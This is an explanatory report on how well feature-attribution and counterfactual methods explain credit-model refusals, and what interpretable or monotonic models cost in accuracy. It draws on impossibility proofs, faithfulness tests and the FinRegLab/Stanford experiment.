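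Suppose a lender uses the score f(x) = x², where x is card use relative to some middle level and a higher score is better, so the lender favors both light and heavy card users. Applicants want to gain at least 1 point and can change x by at most 2. Moving down by 2 changes the score by 4 − 4x, which is enough only if x is at most 0.75. Moving up by 2 changes it by 4 + 4x, which is enough only if x is at least −0.75.

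A useful explanation must therefore point down for everyone below −0.75 and up for everyone above 0.75. If it changes smoothly from negative to positive, it must equal zero somewhere in between. An applicant at that point would get no direction, although both directions would work.

Fokkema and colleagues found the same failure in a test inspired by one author's struggle to get a photo accepted for a Dutch rail card. Their program accepts a photo if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. One rejected photo had almost no contrast, and the user could have got it accepted by darkening the background. But the gradient methods gave every pixel zero, SHAP gave them all a barely visible negative value, and one version of LIME gave them all a large positive value. The user could not have learned from any of these to treat the background differently from the face.

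Counterfactuals always provide recourse when it is available, so they cannot always change smoothly with the applicant's data. Near a point where two changes are equally small, one applicant may be told to change their income and an almost identical applicant to change their card debt. An auditor who notices this jump should not assume that either explanation is wrong. Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first, and suggest describing all the directions of change that lead to approval instead of choosing one. They also prove that the conflict between recourse and smoothness disappears if the approved profiles form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two approved profiles would also be approved. The closest approved profile is then unique and changes smoothly with the applicant's data. Models that add up weighted features satisfy this condition, but many others don't.

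A similar conflict arises when a lender retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider features that carry much the same information, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and the next an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. A ranking of the two features must therefore change with the model, treat them as tied, or misdescribe one of the models. Caraker and colleagues checked their proof of this by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. These rankings measure average importance across many people, so the figure doesn't show how often the reasons in one person's letter would change.

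### Are deployed models worst cases?

A lender could reply that nobody would deploy the strange models in these proofs. Developers train credit models on real records, penalise needless complexity and check the results for odd behaviour. A model that gave very different scores at 50% and 50.01% card use would probably fail validation.

The theorems show that a certain inference isn't guaranteed, so they shouldn't be read as a measure of how often explanations fail. Only experiments on trained models, which Bilodeau and colleagues also ran, can measure that. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for finding bugs or exploring data, where a mistaken guess does little harm and someone can check it.

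The objection is weaker as a defence of the explanations that applicants receive, because some of the shapes that cause trouble are ordinary. Fokkema and colleagues need only a quadratic curve, and lenders already look for U-shaped features because they expect to find some. In the experiments on responsiveness, an XGBoost model that nobody had designed to defeat an explanation switched from approval to refusal and back again as one applicant's credit use fell.

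The set F describes what the reader knows about the model, so a well-behaved model doesn't help a reader who can't know that it is well behaved. Two lenders could send identical letters, one based on a smooth model and the other on an erratic one. The first lender's customers could safely draw conclusions that would mislead the second lender's customers, but neither group can tell which kind of model its lender uses. Günther and colleagues propose limiting the model's complexity and telling the recipient about the limit.

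Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach a similar view in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, based on a survey of attribution methods. They argue that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and they offer researchers a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. The checklist would help an auditor, but an applicant would probably need one or two plain facts about the model instead, and some facts help much more than others.

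### Extra facts that restore the inference

Limiting tree depth makes SHAP values informative in the formal sense, but the values still don't show whether a feature should go up or down. In the card example, the rising model and its mirror image, the falling model, are both trees only two levels deep, yet they have the same attribution of +0.2. The theorem also concerns single trees, while gradient-boosted models often add up hundreds. Even if each of 500 trees makes only one split, together they can give a feature 501 levels. A lender that disclosed the depth of its individual trees would reveal little about how simple the whole model is.

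A limit on slope has the same weakness for Shapley values, because a mirror image is as steep as the original. Bilodeau and colleagues confirm that such a limit alone does not solve the problem for SHAP or Integrated Gradients. It does help with other explanations, such as counterfactuals. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the applicant would be approved at 30% card use, with a score of 0.55 against a cut-off of 0.6. If the applicant also knows that the score never changes by more than 0.01 per percentage point, they can infer that anything from 25% to 35% would also bring approval, other things being equal. They could not work out this margin without the score of 0.55.

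Gradients need a limit on how fast the slope itself can change. If that limit is β, then moving one feature from x to y changes the score by roughly the slope times the distance, and the error has a known maximum:

| f(y) − f(x) − f′(x)(y − x) | ≤ (β/2)(y − x)²

Suppose the risk score at 50% card use rises by 0.01 per percentage point, and this slope can change by at most 0.0005 for each point of card use. Cutting card use by ten points would then lower the score by between 0.075 and 0.125. The limit on how fast the slope changes only has to hold near the applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative if the lender also discloses how far around the applicant it remains stable and how much it can vary within that distance.

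A guarantee of monotonicity, meaning that higher card use never lowers the risk score, would resolve the card example by ruling out the falling and peaked models. The applicant could then also infer from the size of the attribution that a large enough cut in card use would reduce the score by at least 0.2. The average score is 0.5, so at least one level of card use must score 0.5 or less, and the guarantee means that this level is lower than the applicant's. The applicant still couldn't tell how large the cut must be. Under the rising model, going from 50% to 41% would not lower the score. The same reasoning applies to each feature of an additive model.

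Monotonicity also makes it easier to compare applicants, if the attribution method respects it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines demand monotonicity as follows: if a model's score never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature for one person, with everything else fixed, should never lower its attribution. Baseline Shapley values have this property, which *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) discusses for credit models in which more past-due payments should mean more risk. *Explaining Risks* (2025) adds that if including a feature never lowers the score, its baseline Shapley value can't be negative. An applicant with more late payments than the reference profile would then never see late payments counted in their favour.

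Integrated Gradients can break the rule about comparisons. The score xy/(x + y) rises with both features. With a reference profile close to zero on both, Integrated Gradients attributes 0.25 to x for someone with x = 1 and y = 1. For someone with x = 3 and y = 1, it attributes only about 0.19 to x, although the total score is 0.75 rather than 0.5. The Baseline Shapley value for x rises from 0.25 to 0.375. If x were the number of late payments, a reader comparing the two people's Integrated Gradients might wrongly conclude that extra late payments mattered less.

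When features interact, monotonicity gives the direction in which to change a feature but can't guarantee that the change will be enough. In the earlier example, the penalty applied if either of two factors was bad, so correcting only one had no effect. A counterfactual avoids this problem because the lender has already run the model on the changed profile. Monotonicity then guarantees that a larger change in the same direction would also work, as long as nothing else about the applicant or the model changes.

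## Tests of whether disclosed factors drive the model

The proofs about attributions don't show how often explanations of ordinary credit models are wrong, so researchers have tried to measure it. Complex models, unlike scorecards, don't come with a list of the true reasons for a decision. Researchers therefore have to run experiments on the model and judge the explanation by the results.

Most of these experiments take one of four forms. In the first three, the tester changes the listed features, deletes them, or deletes everything else, and checks how the score changes. In the fourth, the tester plants a known cause in a model and checks whether the explanation method finds it.

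### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

An attribution implies a prediction. If it gives late payments 12 risk points, then removing the late payments should lower the applicant's risk score by 12. Infidelity measures how far such predictions are from what happens:

INFD(φ) = E[ ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ]

Here s(x) is the model's score for the applicant, with higher scores supporting the refusal, and φ is the set of attributions. I is a change to the applicant's data, which the tester draws at random from a chosen distribution. The product φ·I is the fall in score that the attributions predict, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall. E averages the squared difference between the two over many changes, so a lower result is better.

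A refusal letter contains no numbers, so it needs a different test. The two earlier checks on the scorecard applicant's four reasons both work on a plain list of features, R. Researchers call them comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

COMP(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R)

To measure comprehensiveness, the tester deletes the listed features, and a larger fall in the model's score is better. To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps only those features, and a smaller fall is better.

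Shanklin and colleagues prove that these three measures can contradict each other by constructing a model with four yes-or-no features. The credit labels below are invented, but the numbers follow from the proof. The applicant has all four credit problems, and deleting a problem means replacing it with a clean record.

| Problems left in the application | Risk points |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
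| All except late payments | 8 |
| All except high balances | 17 |
| All except short history | 18 |
| All except inquiries | 19 |
| Late payments and high balances | 1 |
| Late payments and inquiries | 5 |
| High balances and short history | 7 |
| Short history and inquiries | 6 |

Suppose three methods explain the refusal. Each gives attributions for late payments, high balances, short history and inquiries, in that order, and the two factors with the largest attributions become the reasons in the letter.

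| Explanation | Attributions | Reasons in the letter | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | Late payments, high balances | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | High balances, short history | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Short history, inquiries | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. Explanation A predicts exactly how the score changes when any one problem is removed, so its infidelity is zero. But the two problems in its letter produce only 1 point on their own, which gives it the worst sufficiency of the three. B is slightly better than C on sufficiency, because keeping only B's pair of problems leaves 7 points and keeping only C's leaves 6. C is better on comprehensiveness, because removing its pair leaves 1 point, while removing B's leaves 5.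 The model is an ordinary one, in which an extra problem never lowers the score.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a tester has to choose a measure based on what the explanation is for. An applicant who plans to fix everything in the letter would probably care most about comprehensiveness. Someone checking whether the stated reasons could have justified the refusal would care more about sufficiency.

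The choice of measure can also make a test circular. Shanklin and colleagues translated eight published measures into a common form, then worked out which test the Wells Fargo procedure implicitly applies when it picks the factors with the largest Shapley values. The test replaces many different groups of factors, D, with the reference applicant's values and calculates a correlation:

Corr( s(x) − s(x without D), share of the listed factors that are in D )

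The test gives more weight to very small and very large groups. With these weights, among lists of the same length, the one with the largest Shapley values always has the highest correlation. A lender that used this test to check its Shapley-based letters would learn nothing, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the letters.

Other measures ignore whether a feature raised or lowered the score. One of the eight adds random noise to the top-ranked features and records the absolute change in the score, so a feature that helped the applicant can count as much as one that hurt. That may be fine for a developer looking for bugs, but a refusal letter should list only what counted against the applicant.

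### Impossible applicants

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from research on text, where a tester can remove words. A model that evaluates loan applications usually needs some value for every feature, so the tester has to replace a feature's value with an average, a reference applicant's value or a code for missing data.

Changing a feature's value may produce an applicant who could not exist, as with interventional Shapley values. For example, an applicant might have three late payments, the latest of them five months ago. If a tester sets the number of late payments to zero but leaves the other feature alone, the application describes a person who has never paid late and last paid late five months ago. If the model's score for this person is erratic, a large fall could make "number of late payments" look more important than it was, and a small one could make an accurate explanation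 look wrong. A test of sufficiency may require replacing nearly every feature, which means 648 substitutions for a model with 652 features and four disclosed reasons.

Alternatively, testers can delete the feature from the training data and retrain the model. This avoids testing on impossible applicants, but the retrained model is not the one that refused the loan. It may also rely more on a similar feature, making the deleted one look unimportant even if the original model depended on it. Testers can also replace related features together, or compare the applicant with real people instead of substituting values.

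### How correlated features spread the credit

Correlated features complicate the explanation as well as the test. Suppose that, compared with the reference applicant, an applicant gets 90 more risk points for a record of lateness and 60 more for high card balances. In one model, all 90 points come from the number of late payments. In another model trained on the same records, 30 points come from each of three nearly identical measures of lateness.

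The two models give the same score to anyone whose three measures agree. But lateness ranks first in the first model's Shapley values, with 90 points, while card balances rank first in the second model's, with 60, followed by three measures of lateness with 30 each. Both sets of values are correct. An applicant who received only the top reason would hear about lateness from one lender and card balances from the other.

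A test that changes one feature at a time has the same weakness. In the second model, improving one of the three measures of lateness lowers the score by 30 points, while improving all three lowers it by 90. A tester who changes only one could easily conclude that lateness matters a third as much as it does. Some methods, such as conditional Shapley values, can shift credit to a feature that the model never uses.

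### The FinRegLab and Stanford experiment

FinRegLab and Stanford researchers ran the most detailed test on credit models together and first published results in 2022. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, in which the researchers asked technology companies to explain refusals by identical models and then checked the answers.

The researchers used credit bureau records of more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in the United States between November 2011 and May 2012. They trained four models to predict whether a person would seriously fall behind on a card, have card debt written off or go bankrupt within two years. The last column below gives the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing would give 0.5.

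| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

The researchers set the approval cut-off at a 10% predicted chance of default and picked 3,000 people whom the XGBoost model would refuse. Five companies named four features behind each refusal. The researchers added four open-source versions, making nine tools in all, six based on SHAP and three on LIME.

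Four of the SHAP tools ranked features by their raw SHAP values, so their lists contained the features that had raised the predicted risk most. The other two ranked by absolute value, which can put a feature on the list because it strongly favoured the applicant.

Blattner and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they found the applicant most similar to the refused person on the four listed features and checked whether the model would approve this "nearest neighbour". If the four features explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the neighbour too. In the second, they improved the four features where possible and recorded the change in predicted risk. They repeated both tests with four randomly chosen features. The table shows the average results.

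| Model and tool | Neighbours approved | Change in predicted default risk | Applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP ranked by raw value | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex models, random features | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP ranked by raw value | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
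| Logistic regression, random features | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP ranked by raw value did clearly best, with at most 6% of neighbours approved for any of the four tools that used it. SHAP ranked by absolute value came second, with up to 24% approved. LIME was barely better than chance. Its results ranged from 20% to 42%, so at least one version did worse than the average random list, and changing the features LIME named often raised the predicted risk. The open-source tools did about as well as the commercial ones, and the choice between raw SHAP and the other approaches mattered more than how a company had set up its tool.

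The 4% figure is less impressive when compared with the random list, because 67% of neighbours were already refused with random features and the good tools raised this to 96%. A neighbour who matches someone on recent late payments is also likely to resemble them on dozens of related features, any of which might be the real cause. A feature the model ignored could therefore do well on this test if it was closely correlated with one the model used.

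The second test partly addresses this problem. Blattner and colleagues also improved the four features most correlated with the listed ones. On the complex models, improving the features selected by each raw SHAP tool lowered the predicted risk more than improving the correlated substitutes did. The features selected by LIME outperformed their substitutes in only 56% of comparisons.

However, the changes were small. Whichever of these tools chose the four features, improving all of them left at least 85% of the applicants refused. The average change in predicted risk was about 17% of its standard deviation among the 3,000 people. Blattner and colleagues attribute this partly to applicants who were far from the cut-off and partly to the model's 652 features, each of which gets little weight. They also kept each feature within the range found in the data. Small changes would be expected if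 the model spreads its weight across several versions of each problem, so they don't necessarily mean that the tools chose the wrong problems.

On logistic regression, the two tests favoured different tools. Fewer neighbours were approved with raw SHAP than with LIME (9% against 18%), but improving LIME's features lowered the predicted risk more than improving SHAP's. The first test resembles sufficiency because it holds the listed features nearly constant while the rest vary. The second resembles comprehensiveness because it changes only the listed features. The contradiction in Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model can therefore also occur with real credit data and one of the simplest models in use. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME may have done better here because it approximates a model with a straight line, which suits logistic regression.

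Some companies also explained models that they had built themselves from the same data. Improving four features got 11% to 38% of refused applicants approved, depending on the model. The first two features on the list produced a bigger change than the last two 50% to 78% of the time, where 50% is what a random order would give.

The study has several limits:

- The researchers had no true reasons to compare with, so they could show that one list did better than another, but not that it contained the four most important features.
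- The credit bureau required them to hide the names of some features from the companies. They therefore couldn't test how lenders turn features into reason codes, a step that can change which problems reach the letter.
- The models had not been through the repeated testing and revision that a lender would normally carry out.
- The report doesn't identify which company's tool produced which result, so a lender can't use it to choose a supplier.

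The study's funders were JPMorgan Chase, the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth and Flourish Ventures.

### How often explanations agree

An applicant might expect two good tools to give the same reasons for the same refusal. Blattner and colleagues counted how many of the four listed features each pair of tools had in common, then repeated the count after sorting the features into 14 broader categories, such as loan balance, credit utilisation and severe delinquency.

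| Tools compared | Shared features, logistic regression | Shared features, complex models | Shared categories, complex models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tools | 1.76 of 4 | 0.74 of 4 | 1.50 of 4 |
| SHAP ranked by raw value | 2.38 of 4 | 1.79 of 4 | 2.25 of 4 |
| LIME | 1.14 of 4 | 0.31 of 4 | 1.51 of 4 |

Two lists of four features drawn at random from 652 would share about 0.02 features on average, so even LIME's 0.31 is well above chance. But on the complex models, the tools that did best in the tests agreed on fewer than half of the reasons. Two of these tools could both pass the tests while giving largely different reasons for the same refusal by the same model.

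Blattner and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement among good tools disappears once one groups features more broadly and accounts for correlations, because the tools often choose different versions of the same information. One tool might list the change in all monthly balances, for instance, and another the change in store card balances. The counts support a weaker conclusion. Sorting features into 14 categories raises agreement from 1.79 to 2.25, which removes about a fifth of the disagreement. Using only four categories, based on the type of loan, raises agreement to 3.10, but with so few, many lists would overlap by chance. An applicant would also learn very little from a reason such as "credit cards".

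The same type of tool can give different reasons for different models, and both sets of reasons may be correct. Lists from raw SHAP for the XGBoost model and the larger neural network overlapped by 30%, although the two models predicted default about equally well. The models may have learned to rely on different features. An applicant who receives different reasons from two lenders can't tell whether the lenders' models differ or only their explanation tools.

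Krishna, Han and colleagues had already described such conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists and compared popular explanation methods on real datasets. They found that the methods often disagreed and that practitioners tended to resolve the conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb.

Faithfulness tests would be a more principled way to choose, but they disagree as well. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study of these tests by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, who concluded that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

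Some disagreements between tools come from settings that a test should hold constant, such as the reference group. A lender should check that both tools compare the applicant with the same people before deciding that one is wrong.

### Planting a known cause

In a planted-cause test, unlike the other tests, the tester knows the true reasons for the model's decisions. The tester writes a model with a known rule, runs the explanation method on it and checks whether the method finds the rule. The tester can also plant the rule in the training data, but must then confirm that the model learned it. If the model didn't learn the rule, a method that correctly reported no effect would appear to have failed.

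Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give a small example in which exact SHAP values fail. The model is a decision tree with two yes-or-no features:

| First feature | Second feature | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.5 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

One person has "yes" for both features and a score of 1. Changing only the first feature raises the score to 1.5, but changing only the second leaves it at 1. So the first feature affects this person's score, while the second has no effect as long as the first stays the same.

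SHAP gives the opposite answer. If all four profiles are equally common, the average score is 0.75. Among people with "yes" for the first feature it is 1, and among those with "yes" for the second it is 1.25. There are two orders in which to add the features:

- If the first feature comes first, it raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1, and the second feature then adds nothing.
- If the second feature comes first, it raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1.25, and the first feature then lowers it to 1.

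The first feature's effects are +0.25 and −0.25, which average to a SHAP value of 0. The second feature's effects are 0 and +0.5, which average to 0.25. An explanation that listed only the feature with the highest SHAP value would include the second feature, which could not have changed this person's score by itself, and omit the first, which could have.

The SHAP values correctly describe how this person differs from the average, since learning that someone has "yes" for the second feature does raise their expected score. But this doesn't help a person who wants to know which feature to correct. The example also shows that a SHAP value of zero doesn't prove that a feature had no effect. The model may not use the feature, or the feature's effects may cancel out across the different orders in which features are added.

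Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change the quantity it divides. For example, the quantity could be 1 for every profile with the same score as the person and 0 for every other profile. The first feature would then get 0.5 and the second 0, which matches the effect of changing each one.

One invented tree doesn't show how often lenders' models behave this way. A lender could also rule out this tree by requiring the model to be monotonic, because the first feature raises the score for some people and lowers it for others. The example is still useful because it separates errors in the definition from errors in the software, since better sampling would not change the result.

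### Guessing a model's behaviour on eight datasets

Researchers can also create a kind of answer key for a trained model by running it many times. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* includes experiments of this type, which check whether the failures described in its proofs also occur in ordinary neural networks. The experiments cover three image datasets and five tabular datasets, on credit approval, wine, chess, proteins and abalone (a shellfish).

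Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset and picked 20 examples to explain. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the example and moved the feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range. The model's scores for these copies showed whether increasing the feature would raise the output more than decreasing it would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. The researchers then tried to answer both questions from the attribution alone, using 40 thresholds for how large it had to be.

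SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only near the example, including LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data but often did no better than guessing. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough that the slope at one point was a good guide to their behaviour nearby. They stress that users cannot know in advance whether a method will work for their task unless they already know a lot about the data and the model.

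These results seem to contradict the FinRegLab experiment, where SHAP did well and LIME did badly on complex models. The difference is probably due partly to the size of the models, since most of the tables had only about ten features. The two studies also tested different abilities. Blattner and colleagues used the tools to choose which features to change, but chose the direction of the change themselves. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the tools could predict the effect of a small change, including its direction. SHAP can correctly report that card balances set an applicant apart from approved borrowers without showing whether slightly lower balances would help. A lender can therefore cite the FinRegLab results to support giving "credit utilisation" as a reason in a letter, but they offer much less support for advising the applicant to "lower your utilisation".

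The same paper estimates how many model runs it would take to answer such a question directly. In its example, a tester checks whether small changes to ten features can affect a model with a known limit on its slope. With about 20,000 runs, the tester would find an effect more than 90% of the time and never report one that wasn't there.

### What the tests support for a short list of reasons

When the task is only to name a few factors that counted against someone, the evidence favours SHAP with features ranked by raw value. In the FinRegLab experiment, these lists distinguished refused applicants from approved ones and did better than lists of closely correlated features, even with 652 features to choose from. Ranking by absolute value is hard to justify for a refusal letter, and LIME's results on complex models were too poor to rely on without strong evidence from the lender's own model.

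The evidence is weaker for the claim that the list contains the four principal reasons. If two tools both pass the tests but share fewer than half of their features, at least one has left out a feature that the other ranked in its top four. Lenders can better support the claim when they report groups of related features, because the tools agree more often about groups and a group's importance does not depend on how the model divides it among nearly identical features. Lenders also have little basis for treating the order of the reasons as precise.

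FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concluded that some techniques gave reliable information about important aspects of a model's behaviour, but that none was best for every regulatory task. Lenders, regulators and researchers were still debating whether that information was sufficient. In its 2026 framework, FinRegLab describes some common techniques for assessing and managing complex models as well accepted, and says each lender has to manage the risks in choosing, setting up and validating its tools.

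The 2023 experiment is a better guide to how a lender should do that validation than to what the results will be. Its models were relatively unpolished and its applicants sought credit in 2011 and 2012, so a current lender's model could produce better or worse lists. But the lender can repeat both tests on its own refusals, with random and correlated features for comparison. It can also test the reason codes that applicants receive, which the researchers could not do. If improving every feature under "recent delinquency" lowers an applicant's predicted risk by less than improving those under a code that the letter left out, the lender has reason to investigate that letter.

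## Models built so that their factors can be stated exactly

Lenders can avoid much of the need for such tests by restricting the model before training it, so that the factors in the letter are the ones the model adds up or checks. FinRegLab reports that some lenders severely limit their models' complexity, and supporters of this approach call such models "inherently interpretable". Others allow more complexity and calculate the reasons afterwards, and most do some of both.

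### Reading a reason from an additive model

A scorecard is a simple additive model. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, describes a more flexible kind, the generalised additive model, which has a curve for each feature instead of a row of points:

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In credit, g(p) would usually be the log-odds of default. β₀ is the starting value for everyone, and fᵢ is the curve for feature i. Separate curves can't represent interactions between features, so many versions add terms for selected pairs.

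The explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft researchers developed, learns these curves with boosted trees. Each small tree uses only one feature or one pair of features, so adding up a feature's trees gives its curve.

Suppose a lender uses such a model and refuses anyone with more than a 20% chance of default. We can compare a refused applicant with a low-risk reference applicant.

| Term in the model | Refused applicant | Reference applicant | Difference |
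|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Card use (85% against 10%) | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| Late payments last year (2 against 0) | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Oldest account (3 years against 10) | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Card use and late payments together | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total log-odds | −0.4 | −4.3 | 3.9 |
| Chance of default | 40% | 1.3% | |

The last column lists the reasons, which anyone with the model can check by subtraction. Without the pair term, the differences would equal the Shapley values.

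The lender must choose how to divide the pair term's 0.5 between late payments and card use. Late payments come first with 1.6 if they get all of it, but card use comes first with 1.55 if the two share it equally. The lender could avoid this choice by listing the combination as a separate reason, but it would still have to choose a reference applicant, as with any attribution.

The curves also show what would have changed the decision. Suppose the card-use curve is at −0.1 for someone using 30% of their limit, and the pair term is zero there. Paying the cards down to 30% would then lower the log-odds by 1.5. This would reduce the chance of default to 13%, so the lender would approve the loan.

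A curve can be exact and still be hard to understand. Koike argues that explainable boosting machines and similar methods often learn curves too jagged for experts to check against what they know. Koike's model allows only a single smooth hill or valley for each pair of features.

### Small trees and rule lists

In a small decision tree, the reason for a decision is the path the applicant took through it. A rule list is simpler still. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for:

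- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. For a 40-year-old with five earlier offences, the last rule is the complete reason.

A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising:

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS found this one in under a minute. A short list suits yes-or-no decisions better than loan pricing, because everyone who meets the same rule gets the same prediction.

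### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint forces the score to move in only one direction as a feature rises. XGBoost and similar programs impose it while building each tree, by rejecting splits that would break the rule and limiting leaf values. The developer has to choose the direction. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, constrained a feature only when economic reasoning and earlier research clearly indicated the direction.

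Neural networks are harder to constrain because each feature affects the score along many paths. The credit bureau Equifax sells a network called NeuroDecision, which is constrained so that each feature's combined effect along all its paths has the same direction for every consumer. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, by Equifax researchers McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, describes the network.

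Constrained trees and networks can still contain thousands of interacting parts, so the lender needs an attribution method to rank the reasons. The constraint helps by placing the best value of each feature at one end of its range. Lenders can then use a method called "points below maximum", which for a logistic regression is:

points lost on feature i = weightᵢ × (best valueᵢ − applicant's valueᵢ)

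For the neural network, McBurnett and colleagues calculate Shapley values against a profile with the best value for every feature. In their example, every feature lowers the score, so none of the listed reasons could be a factor that helped the consumer.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models rather than on black boxes that are explained afterward. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, Rudin reasons, nobody would need the original model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. Even if such explanations are right 90% of the time, a person who receives one can't tell whether theirs is in the other 10%.

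This argument works well against proxy models and LIME, but less well against Shapley values, which can be exactly correct. Rudin also objects that even a correct explanation may leave out too much to show what the model is doing, and the later proofs about attributions support that objection.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, over half the assessments will contain an error. The three-rule list was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. However, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. It also illustrates Rudin's point about incentives, since a company would struggle to charge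 for three rules.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the features are meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by using interpretable models to find and correct faults in the data.

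Rudin suggests two rules. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other, weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### How much accuracy the restrictions cost

Monotonic constraints usually reduce predictive performance only slightly. Koklev trained three kinds of boosted trees with and without them on five public datasets. The table gives averages over the three kinds of trees. The Brier score measures the error in predicted probabilities.

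| Dataset | Training records | Features constrained | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The loss was almost zero on the two largest datasets. It was greatest for the Polish companies, where the constraints covered the most features and made the predicted probabilities noticeably worse. That would matter to a lender that sets interest rates from those probabilities. These models were only partly monotonic, so constraining every feature could cause a larger loss.

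Additive models lose somewhat more accuracy. *TabArena* (2025) compared methods on 51 datasets, several of them about credit, and measured how much lower the best method's error on each dataset was than every other method's. The average gap was 14.4% for the tuned explainable boosting machine, 9.1% for XGBoost and 30.6% for linear models. As a rough illustration, if the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.80 on a dataset with exactly these gaps, XGBoost would have about 0.81 and a linear model about 0.75.

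How much accuracy these models lose depends on how much the features interact. In Koike's tests, an explainable boosting machine without pair terms had an average error of about 100 when predicting bicycle rentals, and adding pairs reduced it to 49. On a diabetes dataset, pairs raised the AUC only from 0.829 to 0.831. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared seven interpretable methods across 79 classification datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* and found no stable ranking. A dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. A lender therefore has to test the methods on its own data, as Rudin's weaker rule would require.

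Plain logistic regression can perform much worse than XGBoost. In the results of Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, its AUC was about 0.056 lower on the Taiwan credit card data. The gap was only about 0.019 on East African survey data, where the models predicted who had a bank account.

Tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and then predict from examples in a new one, now lead the TabArena accuracy rankings. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best method's error on the 38 classification datasets averages 16.4% below that of the explainable boosting machine. If lenders adopt these models, getting an exact explanation could mean giving up more accuracy than it does now.

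Rudin is therefore right that a large loss isn't inevitable, but small differences are common. Whether a difference of 0.01 in AUC justifies a black box depends on how many decisions it changes and who is affected.

### Whether restricted models exclude people

Zest AI argues that less accurate models harm borrowers by leading lenders to approve people who can't repay or refuse people who can. It says Black and Hispanic applicants suffer most because lenders already refuse them more often. According to the company, switching to its models has in many cases raised approvals for these groups by 40% without increasing the risk of default.

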